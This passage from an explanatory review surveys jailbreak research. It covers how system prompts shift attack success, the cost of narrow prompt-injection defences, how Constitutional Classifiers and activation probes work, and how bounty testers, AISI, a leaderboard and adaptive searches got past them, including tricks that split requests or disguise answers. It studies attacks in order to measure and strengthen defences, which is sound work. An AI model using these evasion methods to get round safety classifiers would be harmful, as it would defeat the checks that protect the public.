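Developers usually test a model in its default state, but companies that use it add their own instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then tried the same jailbreaks on the models with system prompts that gave them one of five personalities, such as conscientious or agreeable. None of these system prompts concerned safety, and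 without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request in every state.

One attack that uses the target's output scores succeeded on 2% of 50 requests against Llama 2 7B by default, and on 58% when a system prompt made the model conscientious. A system prompt could also reduce an attack's success rate by a similar amount, as when AutoDAN's rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%.

Park and colleagues also report that for 18 of 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality had a higher success rate than the default. Chance alone would produce nearly the same count. If the default and the five personalities were interchangeable, the default would rank highest one time in six, and some personality would beat it in about 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence that personality affects the success rate.

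Ordinary role prompts that users share online had similar effects. The same attack succeeded 14% of the time on Llama 2 13B by default, and 15 such prompts changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. The largest increase came from a prompt for a philosophy tutor. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe across models and attacks. The researchers could use the model's activations just before it answered to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. This suggests that system prompts shift an internal state related to refusal, though the researchers did not test whether that shift causes the change in success rate.

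A model's robustness depends on its settings as well as the text it receives. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Customers who choose the faster setting may not know that it is less robust. A guarantee that holds in deployment must limit $H$ for every system prompt and setting that customers may use, and for every prompt that an attacker may send.

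### Are narrow defences still worth having?

Narrow defences are inexpensive, and Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Narrow defences also slow some attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. However, PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%.

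The effect varied more for human attackers. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. On another version, the success rate rose from 28.8% without a defence to 43.7% with Spotlighting, perhaps because different people took part or had more practice.

Others object that these tests give the attacker too many resources. Schwinn and colleagues argue that an attacker without constraints can usually get past any defence, so tests with such an attacker work better as sanity checks than as realistic threat models. Limbach and colleagues call the amount of compute that Nasr and colleagues used unrealistic. This criticism may be fair for the reinforcement learning attacks, which involve training a model, but it is much less convincing for the evolutionary search, which never sent more than 800 queries and usually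 needed fewer than 100. The audit by Pratap and colleagues required no search, since anyone can copy a public jailbreak.

Query limits could still help when a company runs the model itself. OpenAI suspended the IHO researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a grant for this kind of testing. An attacker can get around such limits by preparing attacks on another model. With 128 tries per request, IHO trained on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5% of requests against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter. That figure comes from the automated judge, but the rate remained high after manual correction.

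The best argument for narrow defences is that combining several may stop more attacks than any one alone. Adding a detector to the model with circuit breakers lowered IHO's success rate from 62% to 35%, and adding it to an undefended Qwen model lowered the rate from 87% to 55%. The relative reductions were similar, at 44% and 37%, so the detector's protection added to that of the circuit breakers. But 35% is still high, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks got past combinations of filters.

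Some narrow defences against prompt injection may hold by design. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because injected instructions cannot change that plan, so the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. These systems suit only a limited range of tasks.

### Proposals for better evaluation

Image researchers largely solved the problem of weak tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run on a new defence without tuning. No equivalent exists for language models. Limbach and colleagues offer IHO as a step towards one, because it needs only text output and works without changes on a model with filters around it.

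IHO is a single attack, and a narrow one, because its prompts are about 32 tokens long, which excludes long role-play and conversations. An attacker trained on weakly defended models also does poorly against robust ones, and vice versa, so a fair test may require training a new attacker for each defence. A low IHO score would be better evidence of robustness than a low GCG score, but it would still leave most of the attack set untested.

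Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the problem into parts that they can measure reliably. A benchmark could cover one narrow behaviour, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect without a judge model; this would avoid disputes about what counts as harmful. To test search algorithms, developers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger. A successful prompt then certainly exists, so any failure to find one is due to the search algorithm. This removes the ambiguity that made circuit breakers look unbreakable. They also call for public leaderboards, more work on open models, and research access to commercial models whose versions stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

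They accept that simple tests can miss real weaknesses, such as vulnerability to past-tense and polite requests, which automated attacks had not found. They also suggest measuring attacks by the probability of an agreeing answer. This is reasonable for comparing two search algorithms, but using it to show that a model is safe would repeat the mistake of relying on a surrogate.

In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues expected few outside teams to retest defences for language models, because the work takes so many resources. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences within the year, but they had staff from three leading AI companies and a closed attacker model, resources that most universities could not match. They ask developers to attack their own defences by hand before publication and to release them in a form that others can easily attack.

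Pratap and colleagues propose a less demanding audit, in which anyone about to deploy a defence writes down the assumption it depends on, calculates whether its guarantee can apply at the chosen settings, counts the cases where it makes things worse, and tries at least one attack over several turns. Cisco recommends publishing success rates for each attack strategy and reviewing any model whose rates for single prompts and conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models it tested.

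Park and colleagues propose a stability score for how much a model's attack success rate (ASR) varies across deployments. The score is $1-2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ASR across system prompts. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same default ASR under one attack, 88% and 90%, but scored 0.88 and 0.62. The score is easy to misread because a model that always fails gets a perfect score. Vicuna had the best score of the seven models, 0.98, although its ASR was between 94% and 98%. The highest ASR across system prompts would be more useful to a defender, since an attacker can look for the company whose system prompt leaves the model most exposed.

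## How well do the safeguards on deployed models hold?

Leading developers now aim to ensure that a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, would take a great deal of effort to find. They no longer try to show that a model never gives a harmful completion, and they pursue the new aim only in a few dangerous domains, such as biological weapons. They do this by adding other safeguards around the model, including filters on its inputs and outputs.

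An attack strategy $a$ turns each harmful request $g$ into a prompt $a(g)$. If $G$ is the set of harmful requests in a domain, the strategy is universal when

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}H(a(g),g)\ge\tau$$

Here $H$ is the chance of a harmful completion from the model and its safeguards together, and $\tau$ is a high threshold, such as 75%. Unlike the strongest guarantee, this target allows $H$ to be close to 1 on some prompts, as long as finding a strategy that reaches the threshold takes more resources than attackers have.

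Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic argued for this target in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They worry mainly about a non-expert who wants to carry out a complex process, such as making a chemical weapon. A non-expert needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. If the project takes 20 answers and a jailbreak works on 60% of requests, the attacker still lacks eight answers. The argument is weaker for experts, who may need only one missing step.

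### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safeguard consists of language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful text. Their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and producing new data.

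One classifier reads the prompt. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If its score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, nobody got more than six.

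The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be used commercially. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without the classifiers. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the later version with the low rate of false refusals.

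### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or get the answer in a disguised form that makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Both tricks make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

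Their first remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This takes more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model computes anyway. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

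Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful and a harmless exchange can share the same opening, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_{s}}}$$

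where $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 otherwise, $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, $\sigma$ turns that score into a probability, and BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The weights $w_t$ make errors count most where the probe is most suspicious. It can then call a harmless opening harmless at almost no cost, but a false alarm anywhere is expensive.

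People attacked four versions of the system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute cost | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
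| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and well documented, but the gain in robustness from the first system to the last is less certain. At the first system's rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The protected models also differed, as did some of the questions and prizes.

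Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. That is encouraging, but participants in the bounty programme had also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, and experts outside the programme later found one for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The probe may still make a real difference, because it reads the model's internal state, so the impossibility results of Ball and colleagues do not apply to it.

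### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems, often in cooperation with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

The effort required to jailbreak deployed models has risen sharply in some cases. In one comparison of two systems released six months apart, an expert needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a leader of the institute's attack team, gives the times as about ten minutes and over seven hours. The attack that worked on the first system was public, and the team already knew it.

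The fortyfold figure describes one pair of systems and one kind of harm. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. Times also varied across the latest models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in a public competition. Hours of expert time are a rough measure, since an expert who has broken similar systems works faster than a newcomer.

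In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers for about $330. The search took some 660,000 queries, so a company that monitors for unusual traffic would have a good chance of noticing it. AISI's blog listed no second edition of the trends report by late October 2026, so the fortyfold comparison remains the institute's best-known figure even though the models in it are old.

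### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' flagship models under the same attacks. The team started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. Together, the 67 techniques allow over 100 million combinations.

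The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

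| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results do not depend on a single release. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) is therefore wrong to say the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain tested.

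The judge undercounted successful jailbreaks. On 600 answers that people also labelled, it missed 23.6% of successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate must be lower for the strongest jailbreaks, because ten of them reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, some of the apparent safety of Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology may come from the judge's misses. These misses are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, since people who checked 200 answers from earlier versions of these models found no successful jailbreaks.

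### How the cost is estimated

The $58 is the money spent on queries to Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find just one. This attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 in total. That is how many it takes to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

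$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

where $\bar c$ is the average price of a query, $\bar s$ the share of combinations that pass the first test, $V$ the number of combinations, and $w_v$ the chance that combination $v$ passes both tests. The factor $R$, which is at least 1, raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble one another.

Suppose a query costs two cents, one in 10 combinations passes the first test, one in 50 passes both, and $R$ is 1.5. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, or 35 cents, and the attacker spends about $26 in total. The actual estimates, calculated the same way, range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology.

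The factor $R$ is questionable, because an attacker who picks combinations at random needs the same number of tries on average whether or not the working combinations are alike. The estimates would be lower without $R$. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the cost of labour. They are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices, and the ranking stayed the same under every setting that the researchers tried.

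If no combination works, the sum in the formula is close to zero and the cost has no upper limit. The researchers replace the sum with 3 in this case, because a search that should produce three successes on average finds none only 5% of the time. This gives the figure of about $14,200. The figure is the same for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok, so it mostly reflects how much searching the researchers did. Fable 5 might cost $15,000 to break with these techniques, or they might not break it at all. The figure is also a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

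### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list of techniques is a narrow attack set, even with 100 million combinations. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%, or about 300,000 working combinations. The expert's 500 failed attempts make a number that high less likely.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. Attacks of this kind broke most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and AISI's $330 search was also one of them. The $330 and $14,000 figures concern different systems, so they don't contradict each other, but the comparison shows that a high price under one method is weak evidence of the price under another.

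*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. It used 7,826 harmful requests of many kinds and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
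| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, an adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

TAP succeeded against Fable 5 about 140 times as often as fixed templates did, so a test using only fixed templates would have suggested that the model almost never fails. The newest model was the least robust of the three, although Franco attacked it with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 resisted TAP better than Opus 4.8 partly because it gave no reply to many prompts. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

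These results are compatible with the leaderboard's. Most of the requests concern harms such as hate speech, fraud or copyright infringement, which developers guard against less heavily than weapons. An attack that succeeds on one request in twenty is also far from a universal jailbreak, though it matters for harms where each bad answer does damage by itself.

People who test these systems for a living disagree about how well defences can work. Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, who keep finding more sophisticated methods. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, used to be pessimistic about defences, but the interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a jailbreak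 can become very difficult without becoming impossible.

### The restriction of Fable 5

A much narrower jailbreak had already taken Fable 5 off the market for over two weeks. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

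Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government also asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar concerns.

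Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This approach is hard to apply to software security because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, and a wide margin mostly inconveniences the defenders.

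The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
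- How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the export controls would probably get level 0. That result would favor Anthropic, which drafted the scale.

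The first question compares a jailbreak with other available tools, so a jailbreak's severity can change even when the jailbreak itself does not. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the better-protected model count as less severe, even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.
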